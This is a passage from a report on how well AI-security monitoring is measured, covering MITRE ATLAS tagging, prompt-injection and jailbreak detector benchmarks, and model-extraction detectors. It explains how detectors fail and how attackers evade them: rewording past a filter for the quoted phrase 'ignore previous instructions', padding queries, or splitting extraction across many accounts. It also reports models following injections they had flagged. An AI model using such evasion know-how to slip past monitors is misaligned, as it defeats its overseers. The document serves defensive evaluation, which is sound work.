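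Some of this disagreement is harmless because, as the researchers acknowledge, two vendors may have written rules for different parts of a hacking group's behaviour. The percentages therefore probably overstate the inconsistency. However, the researchers also found rules that detect almost exactly the same activity but have different tags.

The clearest example is a pair of rules for nslookup, a standard tool for looking up internet addresses that attackers can misuse to communicate with a machine they control. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for running it with certain options, and the rules differed only by one extra option in Splunk's. Elastic tagged its rule as T1071, under the tactic Command and Control, while Splunk tagged its rule as T1048, under Exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic's product would therefore suspect that someone was controlling the computer, and an analyst using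 Splunk's would suspect data theft. Elastic later changed the ATLAS tag on its rule for unusual domains, and that change involved the same two interpretations.

A company that buys both products would gain two techniques on its coverage chart from these rules, although both watch for the same command. Part of the apparent benefit of combining products may therefore come from differences in labelling.

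MITRE staff saw less cause for concern when the researchers showed them the results. One argued that varied labels might even be good, since the details of a detection matter more than its tag. That is a reasonable defence of tags as explanations, and Virkud and colleagues accept that experienced analysts can cope with the variety. But it doesn't justify the coverage percentage, which depends on consistent tags.

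A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often choose products by their advertised ATT&CK coverage, and take 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". MITRE advises against treating the matrix as a checklist and warns that detecting one way of carrying out a technique doesn't mean detecting the others.

### Counting the ways to carry out a technique

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since developed a way to measure the problem raised in that last warning. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a method that scores detections on how many versions of a technique they can observe and how good the signals are.

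The method divides each technique into implementations, which are behaviourally distinct ways of carrying it out. For example, an attacker who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can create a scheduled task with PowerShell, the command-line tool schtasks.exe, a Registry edit or an XML file. All four produce the same result but leave different traces. Renaming the malicious program wouldn't count as a new implementation.

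Implementation coverage is then a simple fraction:

implementation coverage = implementations the detections can observe / implementations in the catalogue.

If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules can observe two, its implementation coverage is 25%. A conventional chart would colour the technique green, as it would for a company that could observe all eight.

The quality of a detection has two parts. Robustness is how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid or change. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025), an earlier version of the research, ranks signals on five levels:

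1. Values that change easily, such as a file name.
2. Features of a tool that the attacker brings along.
3. Features of a tool that is already on the system.
4. Behaviour that some implementations of the technique require.
5. Behaviour that the technique itself requires.

An attacker can defeat a level 1 rule by renaming a file. Escaping a level 5 rule means giving up the technique.

The other part is precision, which Feffer defines as how well a signal separates malicious from harmless activity. A signal that does well on one part often does poorly on the other. An unusual file name may be almost certain proof of an attack, but an attacker can change it very easily. A basic system operation may be impossible for an attacker to avoid but also happen thousands of times a day for innocent reasons.

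The Center has built a Detection Coverage Calculator that automates the scoring:

1. A catalogue lists the implementations of each technique. The Center compiled it with the help of a language model from ATT&CK's examples and Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests.
2. A set of mappings connects each implementation to the log fields in which it would appear.
3. A scoring dictionary gives those fields standard values for robustness and precision.
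4. The calculator reads a company's rules in the Sigma format and works out which implementations they can observe and how good the signals are.

This is much better than counting tags, but it still doesn't measure how many attacks a product catches. The calculator takes its precision score from the dictionary, but statistical precision requires counting true and false alerts in real traffic. The fraction also gives every implementation equal weight. If attackers used two of the eight implementations in 95% of cases, a product with 2/8 coverage could catch nearly all attacks if it covered those two, or almost none if it covered two others. The catalogue can include only known implementations.

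*Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, a case study by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, applies the Center's method to 144 existing Sigma rules that use Windows security logs. It concludes that ATT&CK tags alone don't show how deep or how good the detection is. A sequel looks at the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, and finds that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in robustness and precision. Both studies come from the organisation that developed the method and concern Windows, so they support the principle but don't show how large the gaps are in AI monitoring.

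### An illustration with prompt injection

The same approach works for an ATLAS technique, at least in principle. The table below is an illustrative list, not a published catalogue, of ten channels through which a prompt injection (AML.T0051) could reach an AI assistant. A "user filter" reads only what the user enters in the chat window. A "full-text filter" sits next to the model and reads all the text the model receives.

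| Channel | User filter | Full-text filter |
|---|---|---|
| Message the user types or pastes | Yes | Yes |
| Text file the user attaches | No | Yes |
| Web page the assistant opens | No | Yes |
| Document from the company's files | No | Yes |
| Incoming email or calendar invitation | No | Yes |
| Database record or other tool result | No | Yes |
| Description that tells the model what a tool does | No | Yes |
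| Agent's stored memory | No | Yes |
| Message from another agent | No | Yes |
| Words in an image or audio recording | No | No |

The user filter reads one of ten channels, and the full-text filter reads nine. Each filter's vendor could tag it AML.T0051 and claim to cover the technique.

The fractions depend on how finely the list divides the channels. Web pages, documents, emails and tool results could count as a single channel for retrieved content, which would change the scores to one of seven and six of seven. A fair comparison between products would therefore need an agreed list. Even when a filter reads a channel, whether it recognises an injection there depends on its accuracy.

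Robustness and precision are useful here as well. A rule that looks for the phrase "ignore previous instructions", like one that looks for a file name, is easy to evade because an attacker can use other words. An attacker who wants an agent to email data to an outside address will find it much harder to avoid the email tool call. A rule that looks for that call is more robust but less precise, since agents send many legitimate emails.

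*Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) calls an ATT&CK technique ambiguous if the usual data can't show whether the intent behind it was malicious. It recommends using context to resolve the doubt, including the events before and after. In the brochure attack, the employee's request for a summary was this kind of context.

They also argue that a log belongs in a defender's minimum set only if it contains the details needed to distinguish malicious from harmless activity and is reliable and timely enough to justify the cost of collecting it. A tool-call log without request identifiers would probably not meet the first condition.

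### How the Center rated Microsoft's AI alerts

The Center has assessed at least one AI monitor, but against ATT&CK instead of ATLAS. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists four techniques that Microsoft Defender for Cloud's AI threat protection can detect:

| ATT&CK technique | Rating | What the product detects |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop Proxy (T1090.003) | Partial | Access to an AI from the Tor network, which hides a user's location |
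| Defacement (T1491) | Partial | A malicious link in a model's answer to a user |
| Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | Partial | Credentials in a model's answer |
| Cloud Service Hijacking (T1496.004) | Significant | Duplicate requests or unusual volumes that could run up the victim's bill |

The only "significant" rating is for the wallet attacks that Microsoft's documentation places under Impact. The label "defacement" is a loose fit for malicious links, since it normally means altering something like a website's appearance. The Center explains each rating by describing the relevant alerts and gives no test results, so the ratings are expert judgements. Microsoft is a member of the Center.

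The list's four techniques don't include jailbreaks or data poisoning, although the Center's own description of the product says that it provides alerts for both. They were probably left out because ATT&CK offered no suitable technique for them. Someone who judged the product by this list would miss some of its most AI-specific functions. Counting ATLAS numbers in Microsoft's documentation would be similarly misleading, because it contains none.

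### Detection advice in the two frameworks

Tags would be easier to compare if each detection had a shared design, and ATT&CK now comes close to having one. MITRE's April 2026 release had 697 detection strategies for company networks and 697 techniques and sub-techniques. The October release has 703 strategies and 706 techniques and sub-techniques, with about two and a half analytics per strategy.

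The nearest counterpart in ATLAS is AI Telemetry Logging, a mitigation that involves recording a model's inputs and outputs but doesn't include rules for recognising each attack in those records.

Adding several hundred detection strategies to ATLAS wouldn't settle whether a technique is covered. ATT&CK had detection advice in 2022, but Virkud and colleagues judged much of it too vague or unreliable to turn into rules for the techniques that vendors had left out. Still, when MITRE warns that a technique is hard to detect without many false alarms, a buyer knows to question a vendor that claims to cover it. ATLAS users mostly have to identify such techniques themselves.

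Virkud and colleagues suggest that D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, is a better basis than ATT&CK for judging a company's preparedness because it describes defences instead of attacks. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* notes that organisations can also map D3FEND's countermeasures to ATLAS techniques. Such a mapping would show what kinds of defence a company has, but products with the same kind of defence can differ greatly in how well they work.

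### What critics say ATLAS leaves out

Even full coverage of ATLAS would include only the attacks that ATLAS lists. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that the biggest misconception about ATT&CK is that it's a complete list of attacks, when it includes only behaviour that people have repeatedly verified. ATLAS also accepts techniques that researchers have shown only in a laboratory, but it can't include an attack that nobody has reported.

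Some critics think ATLAS also omits whole categories. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) compared several frameworks on seven dimensions. They rated ATLAS "Yes" for AI security and "Partial" for the AI lifecycle and the supply chain. They rated it "No" for content safety, multi-agent systems and tools, multimodal systems (which handle images, audio and other data besides text), and combining all these areas in one framework. Cisco's own framework got a "Yes" on all seven, so the comparison also promotes Cisco's work. Some of the specific criticisms are better supported than others.

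**Content safety.** The criticism that ATLAS omits content safety is accurate. Cisco's framework has 25 categories of harmful content, whereas ATLAS has a technique for jailbreaks but no comparable classification of what a jailbroken model might produce. ATLAS is meant to describe attackers' actions, so it leaves out serious failures that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice to an honest user.

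**Agents and tools.** MITRE and Zenity added their first batch of agent techniques to ATLAS in September 2025, so a flat "No" was already wrong when Cisco published its report that December. ATLAS has grown since, and Cunningham and Dotter describe agents and language models as a major area of that growth.

The criticism applies more strongly to orchestration, the way several agents divide work and pass messages to each other. Chang and colleagues list threats such as impersonating an agent or altering messages between agents. The agent techniques that MITRE and Zenity have highlighted mostly concern a single agent and its tools, memory and settings. An analyst could label a malicious message from another agent as indirect prompt injection, but that label wouldn't show that the attack had spread between agents.

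The "No" for multimodal attacks is also hard to defend. Adversarial images are among the oldest attacks in the field, and ATLAS has a case study of one against a tax authority's facial recognition system. A fairer complaint is that an ATLAS tag doesn't specify the type of data. A vendor can claim AML.T0051 with a filter that reads only text, and a buyer can't tell from the tag that the filter would miss an instruction hidden in an image.

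The usual reply to complaints about gaps in ATLAS is that it was never meant to be used alone. Cunningham and Dotter write that traditional security models remain essential even though they don't capture every attack path that AI creates. This reply is a good one for the conventional parts of an attack, such as stealing passwords from a server, which ATT&CK already describes.

The reply works less well for attacks between agents, which are specific to AI, and it doesn't help with content safety at all, because ATT&CK, like ATLAS, is a catalogue of attacks. If a monitor stops a chatbot from encouraging a distressed user to harm himself, and no attacker was involved, neither framework has a suitable technique for the alert. A company that wants to know how well its monitor handles such cases has to measure that separately.

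## Benchmarks of prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors

Laboratory benchmarks measure how many of the attacks in a test set a detector catches, which technique tags and coverage scores can't show. Researchers have run many such benchmarks on detectors for prompt injection (AML.T0051) and jailbreaks (AML.T0054). The best detectors catch more than 90% of attacks in some tests, but a detector that does well in one test can catch almost nothing in another. Many detectors also flag so much harmless text that analysts couldn't keep up with the alerts.

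### How a text detector produces an alert

Most dedicated detectors are small language models that developers have trained on examples of attacks and of harmless text. A typical one works as follows:

1. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Small detectors can read only a limited number at once, often 512, so the software cuts off longer texts or scores them in segments and keeps the highest score.
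2. The model calculates a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the text looks more like an attack.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold, often 0.5.
4. If the score exceeds the threshold, the software blocks the text, raises an alert, or does both.

singhabhi (2025), in *Protecting Azure AI Workloads using Threat Protection for AI*, a post on Microsoft's blog, describes the last step in Microsoft's products. When a filter called Prompt Shields detects a jailbreak attempt, it blocks or annotates the prompt. Defender for Cloud then picks up the result and creates an alert that contains the prompt, the IP address, details of the user and the targeted resource. The post gives no accuracy figures.

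A general-purpose language model can also act as a detector if prompted to judge each text. The detector can use either the model's one-word verdict, which leaves no threshold to adjust, or the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as a score.

A high score doesn't mean an attack is likely. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), an open detector called PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to the message a banking tool returns after a password change, "Password updated."

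A detector's recall means little without its false-positive rate, because lowering the detection threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. At the default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the injections in one of Liu's test sets and flagged 20% of the harmless texts. At a threshold high enough that it flagged only 1% of the harmless texts, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

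### Screening prompts, answers and whole conversations

A filter on prompts can stop an attack before the model answers, but it has to predict from the request alone what the answer would contain, whereas a filter on answers can check the content directly. In the *BELLS-O* tests (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 65% of plainly harmful requests but 92% of harmful answers to such requests.

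An answer can be hard to judge without the question, however. Anthropic has therefore trained an "exchange classifier", which first checks the prompt and then keeps re-evaluating the conversation while the model writes its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared it with an older system that had separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

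- Against the older system, they found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or 1.9 per 100,000.
- Against the exchange classifier, they found 2 in 226,000 queries, or 0.9 per 100,000.

The result favours screening the whole exchange, but the second group had only two vulnerabilities, so chance could explain part of the difference. The two systems also protected different models, and the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power.

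Screening a model's answers helps less against prompt injection, because the answer may be harmless even when the attack succeeds. In the brochure attack described earlier, the theft showed up in the tool calls rather than the answer.

### Jailbreaks and direct injection

Waibl and colleagues, none of whom works for a company that sells such filters, ran the broadest independent comparison. They tested 19 systems on jailbreaks and direct injection. They ran Lakera Guard, a commercial product, with its default policy and the other dedicated detectors at fixed settings, and asked general-purpose models for a verdict of harmful or harmless.

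The jailbreak test used 17,104 attacks and 1,945 harmless prompts from four collections. The injection test used 462 attacks and 1,766 harmless prompts from two public collections, deepset and Malignant. The table shows averages across the collections.

| System | Jailbreaks: recall | Jailbreaks: false-positive rate | Direct injection: recall | Direct injection: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
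| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | about 52% | about 31% | about 58% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | about 66% | about 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | about 46% | under 1% |

Lakera Guard's 81.9% partly reflects how the test requests were labelled. Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into typical jailbreak wording and counted any alert on them as false. A security team might disagree, since someone who sends such a request may be testing the defences. One of the three collections behind the figure also consists of a single harmless sentence in 836 different wrappings. But the labelling doesn't explain the whole figure, because in a separate test Lakera Guard flagged 20% of 300 ordinary requests with no jailbreak wording. A customer could presumably choose a less sensitive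 policy.

General-purpose models did better on jailbreaks because they flagged far fewer of these harmless requests. They were weaker on injections, perhaps because their instructions mentioned harm but not injection, and an injection can contain a harmless request. The models are also expensive for this purpose. At the prices in the study, screening a million prompts with GPT-5.2 would cost about $1,050.

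*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), an earlier test from the same project, evaluated five supervision systems on the market and concluded that general-purpose models with a very simple prompt consistently outperform them. That still looks broadly right for jailbreaks, but the two best dedicated detectors now lead on direct injection.

The averages also hide large differences within each attack class. Prompt Guard 2 caught 94% of the injections in Malignant but only 23% of those in deepset. The median recall of the 19 systems ranged from 12% to 96% across the groups of jailbreak techniques in the paper's own collection. Implementation coverage is meant to expose such gaps.

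Vendors' tests of their own products warrant more caution. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares DKnownAI Guard, made by the company behind the study, with products from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. DKnownAI Guard came first, with a recall of 96.5% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%. The test mixes attacks on agents with requests for harmful content such as hate speech, so the overall score doesn't show how well the product detects either.

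### Indirect injection

For indirect injection, Liu tested 15 open detectors on three sets of documents and tool results:

- **AgentDojo** simulates an agent's work with email, travel, banking and messaging tools. This set had 432 tool results with injections and 585 without.
- **τ-bench** simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu planted known attack texts in product names, which gave 584 results with injections and 1,533 without.
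- **BIPIA** contains emails, tables and programming answers, with 2,435 injected texts and 1,200 clean ones.

For the two agent sets, Liu replayed recorded tool calls without a language model and compared the clean results with the injected ones, so the labels should be reliable. The table shows the false-positive rate at the default threshold of 0.5, measured on a separate set of 339 clean AgentDojo results, and the recall at a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless texts in each set.

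| Detector | False positives at 0.5 | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | Recall on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

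PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but 13th of 15 detectors on AgentDojo. Rankings on the two sets had almost no correlation (0.01). PIGuard's BIPIA result and its 92.1% recall on direct injection would have been equally misleading to a buyer.

The most likely explanation is the detectors' training data. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 texts from BIPIA, whereas Horizon-Labs trained its detector on documents and tool results with planted instructions. Training on an attack's wording doesn't seem to be enough for a detector to catch it in a tool result. PIGuard's training data included most of the attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. It caught 52% of the results containing those texts and 56% of the results containing texts that weren't in its training data.

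False positives were more consistent. Detectors that flagged many harmless results on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench as well, with a correlation of 0.67 between the rankings. If a company had let PIGuard block everything it flagged, 60% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks would have failed. A company can measure a detector's false positive rate fairly easily before buying it by running it on the company's own tool results.

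Liu didn't test commercial services, and both agent sets are simulations. Liu also chose each 1% threshold from the same harmless texts used for the evaluation, which makes the detectors look slightly better than they are.

Researchers disagree about whether detectors work better when they know what the user asked for. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) argues that they do, because an injected instruction can look like an ordinary line from a manual. On documents retrieved for an assistant, Meta's original Prompt Guard caught 90% of attacks but flagged 69% of harmless texts, while a ProtectAI detector caught 89% of attacks and flagged 7% of harmless texts. The paper's own system, which also reads the user's question, caught almost 11 percentage points more of the attacks than ProtectAI's detector and flagged harmless texts less than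 half as often.

Liu's results are less encouraging. Giving the user's request to a small detector called Sheltron lowered its recall on AgentDojo from 20% to 9%, although its developers don't document this use. Two general-purpose models that received the request caught 54–78% of injections on the agent sets, fewer than the best dedicated detectors caught. Context probably helps detectors trained to use it, but the evidence comes mainly from their own developers.

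*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested newer general-purpose models on injections in web pages. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate of the frontier models, at 3.8–4.8% depending on how the page was presented to it. The benchmark also compared whether each model flagged a page as an attack with how it behaved when it used the page for a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page in the separate detection test. Models can therefore follow injections that they are able to detect, which suggests that a separate check could catch many of them.

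### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Many harmless prompts contain words that are common in attacks, such as a programmer's question about how to ignore an error. The NotInject dataset tests whether detectors flag such prompts. *InjecGuard* (2024), which introduced the dataset, describes three steps:

1. The researchers compared word frequencies in known injections and in ordinary prompts, and picked out words that were much more common in the injections.
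2. They removed words that the comparison had selected by mistake.
3. They used language models to write harmless prompts containing the remaining trigger words.

NotInject contains only benign prompts, so every alert on it is a false positive. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for several safety filters, grouped by the number of trigger words in the prompt. The percentages imply 113 prompts in each group.

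| Filter | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.8% | – | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Neither the paper's own filter, LLaDA-Guard, nor Google's ShieldGemma had any false positives on NotInject. NotInject contains no attacks, so a filter that never raised an alert would also get a perfect score, and results have to be read alongside a measure of recall. In Waibl and colleagues' tests, the small version of ShieldGemma caught only 18% of plainly harmful requests.

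These filters look mainly for harmful content. Detectors built for injections can wrongly flag more harmless prompts that resemble attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found false-positive rates of 38% and 47% for two injection-trained detectors on difficult harmless prompts. Prompt Guard 2 and a version of Llama Guard 3 had lower rates, 15% and 18%, but caught far fewer attacks.

The benchmark also trained its own detectors and tested different thresholds, but none brought the false positive rate on the difficult prompts down to 10% while keeping overall accuracy high. Such detectors need different training, because about a third of the wrongly blocked prompts scored above 0.9, and a threshold high enough to let them through would also have let through many attacks.

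Success on look-alike prompts may not carry over to other harmless text either. PIGuard was designed specifically to avoid false alarms, yet it flagged 29.5% of the clean AgentDojo results. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AI platforms' input filters often misclassified code review requests, a problem that a software company would notice much sooner than a travel agency would.

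### Figures from live traffic

Benchmarks contain far more attacks than ordinary traffic does, so a developer's figures from real use are valuable. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic ran their latest system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which the system scores traffic without affecting users. It has two stages:

1. A probe scores every exchange as the model writes. The probe is a simple calculation on the model's internal activations, the numbers that the model produces while it processes text, so it adds almost no cost.
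2. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two raw scores, and it flags the exchange if the result is too high:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

It flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of these may have been real attacks, so this is not a measured false-positive rate. But if attacks are rare, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, even if every flag were wrong.

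The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), but the older figure was an increase in refusals, about 19 extra in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live queries, so much of the apparent improvement came before the new architecture.

Nobody can measure recall on live traffic, because the number of unnoticed attacks is unknown. The closest measure comes from an experiment on about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges, using a probe with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that threshold, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. This is an attack success rate, so it can't be converted directly into recall.

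The system also has an easier task than a general detector because it screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary conversations resemble. A detector for every kind of jailbreak or injection would probably struggle to reach such a low flag rate.

### What rare attacks do to precision

The precision formula given earlier shows how much each cut in the false-positive rate improves precision when attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 prompts, including 100 attacks, and its detector has 95% recall. It will catch 95 attacks whatever its false-positive rate, but the number of false alerts depends heavily on that rate.

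| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05% reduces the alerts that analysts review per attack from more than 100 to about six. Better recall hardly helps, since even a detector that caught all 100 attacks with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of only about 1%.

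Most false-positive rates in the benchmarks above are between 1% and 80%. A company could tolerate such rates in a first stage that passes suspicious text to a better detector, as Anthropic's probe does, but not in a system that sends every alert to an analyst.

The usual summary score conceals this problem. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The consultancy Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* uses F1 to compare products from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Lakera and others, so that false positives and false negatives count equally. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of about 97% on a test set with as many attacks as harmless prompts, but about 2% on the million prompts above.

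Most benchmarks are also too small to confirm a very low false-positive rate. Several filters in Waibl and colleagues' content tests flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but the 95% confidence interval for their false-positive rate extends to 1.3%, or 13,000 false alerts per million harmless prompts. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.05% would require about 6,000 harmless prompts with no false alerts.

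### The limits of fixed test sets

Scores on fixed test sets overstate how well a detector will perform against attackers who adapt to it, and they can also be too high for reasons unrelated to attackers.

One problem is overlap between the training and test data. PIGuard's training data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. When Liu tested only the attacks from the other half, PIGuard's recall fell slightly, from 97.9% to 95.1%. Those attacks were new to PIGuard, but they were written in the same style as the training half and placed in the same kinds of document. Removing exact duplicates is therefore not enough to make a test independent. *GuardNet* (2026) cites a study by Fomin which found that ordinary test splits can inflate AUC, a measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless text, by up to 8.4 points compared with testing on a separate dataset.

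Artificial test data can also favour particular detectors. When Waibl and colleagues first ran their content test, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful prompts. Another Mistral model had written some of those prompts, and the researchers suspected that its style made them easier for the detector to catch. After a different model paraphrased the prompts, the detector caught 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

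### The case for using imperfect detectors

Defenders reply that a detector doesn't have to catch everything to be worth having, because it makes attacks take longer. The red-team results in Cunningham and colleagues' study support this. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions against the older system, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none against the latest system in about 1,700 hours, although one attack got detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

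An attacker who has to experiment also gives the detector several chances to raise an alert. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of triggering one, the probability of at least one alert in five attempts would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. In practice, the true figure would be lower because an attacker's attempts resemble each other, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the rest.

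An alert can also start an investigation. Microsoft's alerts include the prompt, user and IP address, so an analyst can look for other attempts from the same account and suspend it if necessary. This works best for jailbreaks and direct injection, where the person who sent the prompt is usually the attacker. In an indirect injection, the user named in the alert may be the victim, like the employee who asked for a summary of the brochures. The analyst then has to find out where the document came from and whether the agent followed the instructions in it.

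## Experiments on detecting model theft and adversarial inputs

The detectors in the previous section classify one text or one conversation at a time. This works badly against model extraction, because each query can be an ordinary question and the attack is visible only in the whole series. Researchers have built monitors that compare queries with each other and with past traffic. In experiments, these monitors catch attackers who don't try to hide, but they do much worse against attackers who imitate ordinary users.

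### Signs of model extraction

In ATLAS, model extraction is sub-technique AML.T0024.002. MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, the page for it in the D3FEND catalogue, doesn't yet list any artifacts (traces such as files or network traffic) for defenders to look for. Researchers and providers mostly use three kinds of evidence:

- **Query volume.** An account may send far more queries than a normal customer, which is the sign that Elastic's probing rule looks for.
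- **Query similarity.** An attacker picks queries that reveal as much as possible about the model, so they may follow a template, concentrate on one subject or lie at unusually regular distances from each other.
- **Account behaviour.** Accounts that belong to one attacker may share a payment method, a device or a network address, or may all turn to the same subject in the same week.

### PRADA, a detector for image classifiers

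The best-known early detector is PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, designed to recognise extraction from query similarity. If someone picks points at random in a bounded space, the distances between them almost follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Ordinary customers' images should behave in roughly the same way. The extraction attacks of the time generated artificial images by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount, which produces spikes in the distances. PRADA works as follows:

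1. For each new image from a client, it measures the distance to the nearest image in a stored selection of the client's earlier images that the model put in the same class.
2. Once it has more than 100 of these distances, it removes the extreme values.
3. It calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, a number between 0 and 1 that is lower the less the distances resemble a normal distribution.
4. It raises an alert if the statistic is below a threshold.

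Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a classifier for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs. The table shows how many queries each attack made before PRADA detected it, at thresholds that produced no false positives. Tramer and Papernot are earlier attacks named after their lead authors. Juuti and colleagues designed T-RND and COLOR.

| Attack | Digits (threshold 0.96) | Traffic signs (threshold 0.87) |
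|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 120 | 430 |
| Tramer | 5,560 | 5,020 |
| T-RND | 130 | Missed |
| COLOR | Not tested | 550 |

Raising the traffic-sign threshold to 0.94 caught T-RND after 440 queries, but it also caused many false alarms on a harmless series of photographs of the same sign taken from closer and closer, which is what a self-driving car would send.

Juuti and colleagues also described two ways to evade PRADA. An attacker can add dummy queries that make the distances look normal, which would take at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as attack queries. An attacker can also divide the queries among several clients, since PRADA analyses each client separately.

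*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) points out that PRADA doesn't generalise to Knockoff nets, an attack that queries the model with natural photographs from public collections. These photographs don't have the artificial spacing that PRADA looks for. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated the attack and found that PRADA was insensitive to it.

PRADA's results also don't carry over to language models. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied PRADA's original procedure to text queries. The procedure raised an alarm on 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers, so an alert was no evidence of an attack.

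### Comparing a window of prompts with normal traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector doesn't assume that normal traffic has any particular shape. It learns the shape from past traffic:

1. An embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. The detector takes a window of 1,500 incoming prompts and compares it with 20 samples of past harmless traffic. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

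   MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the sample − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. The detector raises an alert if the average result exceeds the 95th percentile of the values it gets from comparing harmless samples with each other.

The tests covered 14 pairings of attack queries with normal queries and varied the attacker's share of queries in the window. Liu and colleagues also adapted older methods to the same set-up, including PRADA and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far each prompt lies from the average of normal traffic.

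| Detector | False-positive rate | Recall, 5% attack queries | Recall, 10% | Recall, 25% | Recall, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The false-positive rate is per window, so it produces far fewer false alarms than the same rate per prompt would. A service with a million prompts a day would have about 667 windows and two false alarms daily. But each alert covers 1,500 prompts and doesn't identify which of them came from the attacker.

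The detector needs large windows of prompts. In a test on five of the pairings, when attack queries made up 5% of the prompts, its recall was 74.4% with windows of 1,500 prompts but 1.2% with windows of 100. It also needs clean reference traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of the supposedly harmless reference data, its false-positive rate rose to 62.7%.

The 0.3% is probably too optimistic for a real service, because much of the "normal" traffic came from standard datasets, such as film reviews and news stories, which vary less than real customers' queries. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran an MMD test of this kind on real chatbot conversations. The test produced 11.6% false alarms at a threshold meant to give 1%, partly because the subjects people ask about change from month to month.

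### One campaign, many accounts

An attacker with enough accounts can evade a per-account query limit. If a provider flags any account that sends more than 1,000 queries, an attacker who wants 100,000 answers in a week can send 1,000 queries from each of 100 accounts without exceeding the limit.

| Attacker's accounts | Queries per account | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 50 |
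| 101 | About 990 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

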